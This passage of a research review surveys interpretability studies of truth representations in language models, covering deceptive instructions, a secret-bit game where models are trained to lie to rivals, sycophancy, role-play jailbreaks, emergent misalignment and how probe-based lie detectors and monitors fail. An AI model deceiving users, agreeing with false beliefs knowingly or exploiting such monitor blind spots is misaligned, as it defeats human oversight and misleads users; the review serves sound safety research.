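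In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. It then diverged sharply, and in GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the datasets. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4 to 47.7 percent, still well below the 65.5 percent that the full model reached with correct examples. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

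Part of the cause was late attention heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Halawi and colleagues removed five of these heads from GPT-J, which closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average and barely affected answers after correct examples. They had identified the heads on a toy task, but removing them also helped on real datasets. The copying therefore overrides an answer partly available in earlier layers, much as a prefill can override a strong internal signal of harm.

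A direct instruction to lie may take effect earlier in the network than wrong examples do. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and examined its layers with the logit lens. The lie was already partly formed in intermediate layers at the template tokens just before the reply. This is only one question, but it suggests that a late override may not explain every false answer.

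### What changes under an instruction to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares how models label statements "True" or "False" when told to be honest, when told to be dishonest and label the statements incorrectly, and when given neither instruction. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97 percent under the honest prompt to 10 percent under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B's fell only from 96 to 92 percent, so it mostly did not follow the deceptive instruction.

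The researchers then examined Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They averaged the features over all the statements in a dataset and compared the averages for different prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged between layers 10 and 16. The difference was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The honest and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. Long and colleagues describe these features as flipping.

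Each average covers both true and false statements, so the flip shows only that the deceptive instruction changes the activations, not that it reverses true and false. A feature that detects the word "dishonest" could produce the same result.

The linear probes that Long and colleagues trained also leave open whether the truth direction stays the same or reverses under the deceptive prompt. They trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer that the instruction called for, not whether the statement was true. These probes were most accurate around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Under the deceptive prompt, the target is always the opposite of the truth, so high accuracy shows that the truth is still decodable. But a newly trained probe would succeed in either case.

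### Why two probes can be one

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu isolates this kind of ambiguity with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model replies with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the value.

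The game prescribes giving an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite bit. On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are therefore identical, so training a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe on those trials produces the same probe twice. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Mallen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with Alice's prompts.

On rival trials, the two labels are exact opposites, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs must relate. Take a random rival trial whose secret is 1 and call its score $s_1$, and another whose secret is 0 and call its score $s_0$. With ties counting half, the probe's AUROC for truth is

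$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_1 = s_0).$$

If the target is the prescribed answer instead, the positive examples are the trials whose secret is 0, so

$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_1 = s_0).$$

Adding the two covers every possibility exactly once, which gives

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1.$$

Four invented rival trials show how this works:

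| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the probe is scored on truth, A and B should rank above C and D. Only one of the four comparisons, B against C, has that order, so the AUROC is 0.25. If the probe is scored on the prescribed answer, C and D should rank above A and B, as they do in the other three comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

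An AUROC of 0.25 when the probe is scored against the truth is therefore equivalent to 0.75 when it is scored against the prescribed answer. If the probe had tracked the prescribed answer all along, we would expect a below-chance AUROC for truth even if the model's representation of the truth never changed. But a below-chance AUROC doesn't prove this, because a real reversal of that representation would produce the same result.

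A score above chance is more informative. A probe that tracked only the prescribed answer would rank rival trials in the wrong order, so a probe that ranks them correctly must be using something else that correlates with the truth.

### Training on both kinds of trial

The remedy is to train the probe on data where the two labels differ. Jayabahu trained a second set of probes on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, and tested both sets of probes on the same new rival trials. Some models had learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, while others had received only an instruction. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit at the final layer.

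| Model | Source of the false answers | False answers to rivals (%) | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards (average of three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
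| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, but with a constant answer to rivals | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, but with a constant answer to rivals | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovers the secret perfectly, while the ally-trained probe, reading the same activations, ranks almost every pair of rival trials backwards. This inversion doesn't by itself show that the model had hidden or reversed the truth. The models in the last two rows had failed to learn the game and always gave rivals the same value, so they were wrong about half the time. Their ally-trained probes did not invert, so aliasing makes an inversion ambiguous but doesn't always cause one.

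The better probe is not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. That would give their directions a cosine similarity of −1, and in four reward-trained models it was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. But training on both kinds of trial gave the better probe about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu can show that the secret remained decodable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

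The results depended on which layer was read, as they did in the quirky models. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-trained probe worked well through layer 16 of 42, began to fail around layers 24 to 26, and was almost completely inverted by the final layer. The probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked the secret perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on a plain version of the game without the letter code, the final-layer reading stayed perfect until the model was deceiving rivals in at least 90 percent of trials, then collapsed. A probe on a middle layer remained at least 86 percent accurate.

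It did not seem to matter whether the false answers came from training or instructions. In eight pairs of models from the Gemma and Qwen families, where both the trained and the instructed version played the game perfectly, the ally-trained AUROC was 0.000 for both. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under an instruction, but the instructed model lied to rivals in only 73.5 percent of trials and sometimes misled allies.

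### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu also warns about studies that train a new probe for each prompt and then compare the results. A difference in AUROC may mean that the prompt changed the model's representation, or only that training produced a different probe.

To separate these explanations, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict order to lie. He trained a probe on one wording, froze it, and applied it to the other 14. He also trained a new probe for each of those 14 wordings, using the ally trials. On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, with no reversal. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation.

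The two probes disagreed most under the strictest wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified held-out ally trials with 100 percent accuracy, so the usual check on a probe would not have revealed the problem. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Under two wordings that made the model lie in 80.3 and 80.5 percent of rival trials, the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

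A frozen probe can do worse than a new one. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both kinds of trial in the original game to a version where the model had to work out the secret. One probe's score fell to 0.282, while new probes trained on that version reached 1.000. A study therefore needs both a frozen probe and a new one to support a claim that a representation has changed.

Both also need training data in which complying sometimes means answering falsely. Researchers who train a probe on ordinary text and then freeze it usually use examples where the right answer is also the expected one. A score below 0.5 during a jailbreak could then mean that the model's representation changed, or that the model suppressed what it knew and the probe had tracked the expected answer. The same problem affects probes of models that play characters.

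### Which flips survive the argument

The evidence that the quirky models still know the truth is fairly secure. The middle-layer probes were trained on prompts where the truth and the model's answer agreed, but they matched the truth when the two differed. Probes that had learned to track the model's answer would not have done so. The same reasoning supports the result of Burns and colleagues, whose probe stayed accurate when misleading examples lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

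It is less clear whether Llama-3.1-8B registered the falsehood when it changed its answers in *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026). Kumarappan and Mujoo took 400 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and added arguments from other models for a wrong answer. When three named models argued persuasively for the same wrong answer, Llama switched to a wrong answer on 76 percent of the questions. When the same arguments appeared as the output of a tool, it switched on 98 percent.

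Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe to predict the correct letter from activations without this pressure, then froze it. Under pressure from the three named models, the probe's accuracy at the final layer was 18.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With the tool output, it was 0.8 percent. They interpret this as a directional flip, in which the direction for the correct answer points to the wrong one.

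But without pressure, the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to write, so the probe could have learned to predict the model's next word. If it did, its accuracy under pressure should be close to the share of questions the model still answers correctly. The two figures are within six percentage points of each other in nine of the 12 main conditions. In the other three, two of which involve a user insisting on the wrong answer, the probe was 15 to 21 points less accurate than the model's own answers, so next-word prediction doesn't fully explain the results. A better test would be to train a probe on questions with and without pressure, always using the correct letter as the label.

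The causal evidence doesn't have this problem. Replacing the pressured activations with unpressured ones at layer 18 or later restored 96 percent of the lost probability of the correct answer, and the loss built up between layers 14 and 18. The pressure therefore seems to change the answer in those layers, although the truth could still be decodable after them.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a factuality direction inverted when the model played "opposite day". They refitted the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day contexts to withstand the game, but the direction still inverted on particular topics in longer conversations. Confusion between truth and the opposite-day answer therefore can't explain those later inversions.

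A truth direction can also rotate without reversing. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false answers, with and without a relevant text in the prompt. If $\theta$ is the angle between these two vectors and $v_c$ is the one with context, then a frozen probe along the original direction picks up a separation of only

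$$\|v_c\| \cos\theta.$$

At 60 degrees, a frozen probe detects half of the separation between true and false. At 90 degrees it detects none, and it reverses them only at larger angles. Adarsh and colleagues found that the vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and became more similar in the middle layers. In three of the models, they moved apart again in later layers when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. Context also generally increased the distance between true and false. A frozen probe on a late layer could therefore fail even though true and false were at least as far apart as before.

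Newer evidence that models retain their knowledge when they answer falsely comes from interventions on attention heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, in 12 models from five developers. Pandey ranked each model's heads by how strongly their output distinguished true statements from false ones, and again by how strongly it distinguished correct user beliefs from wrong ones. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In seven models, the heads that mattered for sycophancy also overlapped with those involved in lying on instruction.

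Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. The heads therefore help keep the model from agreeing with a user's error, but it can judge facts without them. Lost knowledge is thus unlikely to explain why the model agrees with the user.

Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. A weaker form of the aliasing problem remains because Gemma usually rejected false beliefs, so comparing wrong beliefs with correct ones partly means comparing disagreement with agreement. However, the signal is probably not just a general tendency to disagree, since agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same heads but an almost perpendicular direction.

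### A secret written in the prompt

The main limitation of Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the secret. A probe with perfect accuracy may be detecting a copy of that text carried forward by the model, rather than a judgment about what is true. Under the criteria of Hollinsworth and colleagues, evidence in the context can be enough to count as a belief. But the game was not designed to test belief, and Jayabahu claims only that the secret can be decoded.

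In a harder version that addresses part of this concern, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to work out the secret. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, while a stated secret was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a copied word. However, the model played poorly, deceiving rivals in only 54.5 percent of trials and answering allies correctly in 73.3 percent. Three attempts to teach the harder version through rewards failed. The clearest result, in which the model always deceives rivals and the probe is almost perfectly inverted, therefore exists only for stated secrets.

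Decoding the secret also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu steered the instructed Gemma model at layer 32 and counted how often it told rivals the truth when the secret was 1. Steering along a joint direction, trained on both ally and rival trials, gave rates from 37 to 52 percent, while the direction trained only on ally trials gave rates from 16 to 93 percent. In the reward-trained model, steering along the joint direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful. The joint direction thus had less influence on what the model said, although it measured the truth better. Even the larger effects don't prove that the model uses a representation of truth, because the steering pushed all answers towards the same value, whatever the secret was.

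Jayabahu does not show that aliasing caused any of the probe failures other researchers have reported. The game has one-word answers, while a jailbroken model may write several paragraphs that mix true and false claims. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely. Researchers can produce these by asking questions whose answers they know, but such examples would not be available for monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

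## Models playing characters with false beliefs

Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that impersonation and fictional scenarios accounted for 51 percent of the dialogues in a challenge where participants tried to break a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven attacks on eight open-weight systems, and role-play and template attacks formed one of the two categories with the highest average success rates. The character can have false beliefs. For example, a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, although it says the Earth is round when it answers as the ordinary assistant.

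Taking on a character changes a model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models playing up to 275 roles and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Steering a model's activations away from the default assistant made it more willing to adopt other identities. Keeping them within a normal range on this measure stabilised its behaviour under persona-based jailbreaks. These results don't show whether the model also adopts the character's beliefs.

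### Historical characters and their errors

Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black studied this question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They chose 15 historical characters, of whom ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they generated 240 false statements, 120 that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, truth can't explain a difference between the two sets.

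Four methods induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. The first was a system prompt describing the character's identity, era and style. The second placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, without ever naming the character. The third, persona fine-tuning, trained the model on 300 replies in the character's voice. The fourth, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. A fifth intervention, emergent misalignment, involved no historical character and served as a comparison.

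The models adopted the roles. Llama identified itself as the character every time under the system prompt and 98 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time with 32 biographical answers.

To find out what the models marked as true, the researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false plain statements. They then placed each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. If $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average probe scores of known false and known true statements, a statement with the score $s$ has the calibrated value

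$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}.$$

The score $c$ is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The "lift" is the change in $c$ that an intervention causes. In Llama, errors that the character would have believed scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a lift of only 0.05. Their score beforehand was therefore about 0.38, well above that of a typical falsehood, perhaps because outdated theories sound plausible. True statements that the character would have accepted scored 0.86 after fine-tuning.

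The researchers also tested whether the model would defend an error. They wrote the false claim into the model's own turn, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 14.2 percent of the errors its character would have believed, compared with 64.9 percent of truths from the character's era. It often withdrew the error while staying in character. Together with the small lift, these results fit the suppressed-knowledge explanation, in which the model speaks as Darwin without treating his mistakes as facts.

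### Errors the character would believe

Role-play did have a selective effect on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much each kind of error moved from its score without a character, and subtracted one change from the other:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}.$$

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.46 with the biographical answers, 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning and 0.56 after Open Character Training. These are uncalibrated probe scores, so they can't be compared with the lifts. The gap was positive for all 15 characters under the system prompt and persona fine-tuning, so the model represented errors as false less strongly when the character would have believed them.

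The gap can be positive even when the scores of believed errors fall, so a positive gap does not mean that an error now looks true. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of believed errors by 0.91, rejected errors by 1.88 and modern truths by 1.73. The gap was 0.97 because the scores of believed errors fell less than those of rejected errors.

The probe could have been detecting the character's opinion rather than the truth, much as unsupervised probes detected Alice's opinion of a film. To check, the researchers trained a separate probe to distinguish errors the character believed from errors it rejected. This probe was 95 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore represents what the character would endorse largely separately from what is true.

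It is less clear whether the gap depends on the particular character. When the researchers replaced the biographical answers with encyclopedia facts, Llama's gap fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. The gap was 0.67 with facts about the other 14 characters, so a historical setting alone may produce much of the effect. In Qwen, only facts about the right character gave a positive gap. The Llama control results come from layer 30, where the probe could no longer tell true statements from false ones once they appeared in a chat format. It still could at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92), so the gaps there are more trustworthy.

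### A comparison with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with replies that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, claiming for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, so the researchers suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies.

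Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

Sturgeon and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. The table compares the effect with the two kinds of character training in Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of follow-up questions that the model answered as if the false claim were true.

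| Intervention | Lift of false statements | False claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen3 8B showed a similar contrast, with a lift of 0.04 after persona fine-tuning and 0.15 with emergent misalignment. The lift for Open Character Training is not strictly comparable with the other two. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same figure as the gap between believed and rejected errors at layer 30. At layer 56, that gap was 0.20.

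The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of open-ended questions, yet its probe readings shifted on subjects far from medicine. The readings rose by 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities and 0.27 for praise of their perpetrators, but only 0.01 for ordinary factual falsehoods. The model's representation seems to have changed on particular subjects.

The behavioural results are less specific. The 56 percent figure covers 13 categories of statement, including several with almost no lift, and the misaligned models defended falsehoods at high rates even in the plain factual categories. They may have become reluctant to back down, though that would not explain why Llama defended only 35 percent of ordinary true statements when challenged.

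The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast in Llama either. The researchers trained a model to play Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number as in the medical dataset. Its lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the emergently misaligned model, and it defended 3.3 percent of its errors, compared with 45.8 percent. But elsewhere the paper reports a lift of 0.28 for a Llama model trained on the same amount of bad advice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Qwen, with 4,000 examples, both lifts were close to zero.

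Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesise that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. One of their arguments is that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, but these figures come from different layers. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so the method that rotated the direction most did not have the largest lift.

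A test with a frozen probe provides better evidence. The researchers kept the probe and calibration from before the training and measured a lift of 0.48 for denials of atrocities, compared with 0.29 for a newly trained probe. Retraining the probe therefore does not explain the shift.

Open Character Training also partly changed what the model represented as true. It lowered the probe's reading of modern truths that the character would have rejected, and Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Prompts, biographical answers and persona fine-tuning did not lower the reading of those truths specifically. What a model represents as true can therefore depend more on how it acquired a character than on how convincingly it plays the character.

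### Misaligned models that keep the truth

Newer experiments suggest that a model can develop emergent misalignment without changing its worldview. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on mildly wrong solutions to more than 60 percent after training on the most wrong ones. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but they still gave the true answer more probability in multiple-choice questions.

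Separate models were then trained on false versions of 12 individual facts. A truth probe measured how much higher the true version still scored than the false one. The larger this gap, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, apparently excluding an outlier about Pluto, and 0.77 on another. When the training answers came from a coherent story in which the false version was true, the models believed it more, and for 11 of the 12 facts they were less misaligned.

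In these models, misalignment was correlated with suppressed knowledge. This is compatible with the lifts for atrocity denial, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the facts they had trained on, while Sturgeon's team probed claims far from the training data. A model might keep the original fact and still shift its representation of other subjects. Testing both kinds of claim in one model would help. So would intervening on the surviving belief, since a correlation across 12 facts can't show that the belief causes misalignment. The measures also diverged in the first experiment, where the truth probe was less able to distinguish the trained kind of error from the truth, even though the multiple-choice answers still favoured the truth.

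Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, likewise attribute emergent misalignment to a change of character. Training on replies written in an evil character caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. But MMLU could easily miss a shift confined to claims about atrocities. They also found that emergent misalignment and persona-based jailbreaks involve overlapping representations, so a role-play prompt may activate some of the representations that harmful training strengthens.

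It is still unclear how stable any of these internal changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the replies. The models' representations drifted back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned.

### True and false answers in the same character

Sturgeon's team put statements in the user's turn, so their readings do not show what happens when a model itself says something false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected models' own answers to questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered once as the ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including conspiracy theorists, medieval physicians and inhabitants of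 fictional worlds. The final set has 8,916 answers to 1,486 questions, which all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

The researchers judged each answer against the model's default belief, which they checked by sampling the assistant's answer five times. By this standard, a character's sincere error counts as a lie. They chose this standard for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whether or not the model is playing a character.

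They then tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes. They first ran the probes on each answer with the system prompt that had produced it, and most did well. But the prompt alone revealed the label, since every answer under a character's prompt was false. To fix this, they put both answers to a question under the character's prompt, as if the model had written both in character. The table gives AUROCs for a selection of the probes on Llama, with true answers as the positive examples. The last column gives results for a test of obedience described below.

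| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, negated facts and answers that conflict with instructions (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts and negated facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
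| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer when asked whether it just lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

Two of these probes fell below chance when both answers had the character's prompt. Taking answers out of their original context does not explain the drop, because the probe that involves asking the model whether it lied scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt.

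The new probe's score of 0.976 is strong evidence that Llama still distinguishes the character's errors from the truth while playing the character. The other probes therefore more likely failed because of their own limitations than because Llama had lost this distinction.

### Obedience, likelihood and the character's opinion

When a prompt tells a model to play a character with false beliefs, giving the true answer violates the instruction and contradicts the character's beliefs. The true answer is also a less likely continuation of the text than the false one. A probe that responds to obedience, agreement with the character or likelihood would therefore label the false answer true and the true answer false. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these confounders, using cases where it conflicts with truth.

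To test for compliance, they gave the model a formatting rule and an easy sum. If the rule required square brackets and the sum was 7 + 6, they compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They also reversed the rule so that the type of bracket would not reveal which answer was correct. A truth probe should rate "(13)" higher, but on Llama nearly all the earlier probes rated "[11]" higher. The only one to score above chance, at 0.956, had ranked the characters' answers backwards under their original prompts, so this score doesn't show that it is a reliable truth probe.

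Making false answers more likely than true ones took a longer set-up. The model played a game that awarded points for factually wrong answers, and the context showed it giving wrong answers in most of the earlier rounds. By the final question, the false answer was the more likely one in every test pair. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.399, while the probe based on a question about lying scored 1.000.

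The system prompt in the persona-belief test described a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it allowed the reply to agree or disagree with her. This separates holding a false belief from obeying an order to express it. Several earlier probes passed this test on Llama, though the probe trained on role-played deception scored only 0.640.

The compliance result is the most worrying for jailbreaks. If a user tells the model to stay in character and insist that a vaccine is poisonous, the false reply is also the obedient one. If a probe scores obedient replies as true, a monitor built on it could miss the falsehood when the jailbreak works. However, a jailbroken model obeys the user while breaking its developers' rules. Von Klinski and colleagues used formatting rules to represent compliance in general, so their test doesn't show whether obeying the user or disobeying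 the developers would affect the probe more in a real attack.

### Training a probe against obedience

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In a third of the training data, the model is instructed to give the wrong answer. One example instructs it to answer "No" to every question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest, although "No" follows the instruction and is far more likely. Jayabahu addresses the ambiguity between truth and a prescribed answer in the same way.

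The probe was trained against the compliance and likelihood confounders, so its perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more informative because its training data contains no characters. The improvement comes only partly from the conflicting answers. A basic probe trained on plain facts and read at the last token of the statement scored 0.607 when both answers shared the character's prompt. Reading it at the token that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898. Putting the training facts in chat format made little difference (0.885), and adding the conflicting answers raised the score to 0.976. The conflicting answers helped most on the compliance test, where they raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

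The probe's reliability varies by model and character. With both answers under the character's prompt, its average score was 0.988 on Gemma 4 but 0.900 on Gemma 3, where one earlier probe did slightly better. The probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may have learned so much about fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

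There must be other confounders, because on Gemma 4 the probe that uses a question about lying scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers shared the character's prompt.

Lie detectors built from role-play may respond partly to wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built such detectors from the difference between a model's activations in deceptive and honest roles. They tested the detectors on answers to hazardous questions, where a model may deny knowing something it does know. In Llama 3.3 70B, a detector based on roles that deny or admit knowledge flagged 88 percent of the false denials, but also 95 percent of the honest ones. When the lies and the honest denials used exactly the same sentence, the three main role-based detectors scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions. One of the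 three beat random directions on a Mistral model, so such detectors don't respond to wording alone.

### Statements from the user and answers from the model

The two main designs measure different things. Sturgeon's team followed the same false statements before and after an intervention, so they could detect small shifts towards truth. Von Klinski's team compared true and false answers within one character, which shows whether the probe still ranks true answers above false ones. A character's errors can move slightly towards the true region and still rank below its true answers, so the protection of believed errors is compatible with an AUROC of 0.976.

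The model's own answers are more relevant to a monitor than statements from the user. A model playing Darwin may process a user's sentence as someone else's claim, and it might never make that claim itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's turn, which reduces this concern. Their design also keeps the words identical across conditions, so changes in phrasing can't affect the reading.

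The answers in von Klinski's main test were not entirely on-policy either. The model gave the false answers in character, but the true ones came from the ordinary assistant, and the researchers inserted them under the character's prompt. The activations might be different if the model itself generated a true statement in character.

Sturgeon's team also used a different probe. They trained it on plain statements and read the last token, like the basic probe that scored 0.607 in von Klinski's test on the same Llama model, but they read a much later layer. Their probe worked at that layer on ordinary statements in chat format, but that check involved no characters. The new probe's result is therefore stronger evidence that role-play leaves the distinction between true and false intact. That result covers only single answers by characters assigned in a system prompt, not roles that a model drifts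 into over many turns.

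## Long conversations that change what the model represents as factual

A model can also take on a role gradually over many turns, without a system prompt that assigns it. Lampinen and colleagues tracked a factuality direction in models' activations during such conversations. By the end of two of them, Gemma 3 27B represented false answers about the topic as more factual than true ones, while its representation of unrelated facts remained stable. This is the strongest evidence that a model's representation of what is factual can change, but it comes from very few conversations, and the direction may track something other than truth.

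### A factuality direction that withstands opposite day

The experiments used two kinds of yes–no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum or whether the model is a language model, should have the same answer in any context. Context-relevant questions concern the topic of one conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word. The researchers filtered out ambiguous questions by hand.

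For every question, the researchers inserted each answer in turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents an answer even if it would never give that answer itself. They trained a logistic regression on 90 percent of the generic questions. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$, then

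$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\, \phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-}) \right].$$

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, because the probe now gives the factual answer the lower score. If both scores fall by 2, the question still adds 5, so a general bias against all answers cancels out. A negative margin doesn't mean that every question has flipped, because a few strongly inverted questions can outweigh the rest.

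The researchers built the first version of the probe using only questions with no preceding text. They then tested it after a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example questions with false answers. The user's opening statement alone greatly reduced the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and adding the two examples reversed it. A direction for ethics, built in the same way, also reversed.

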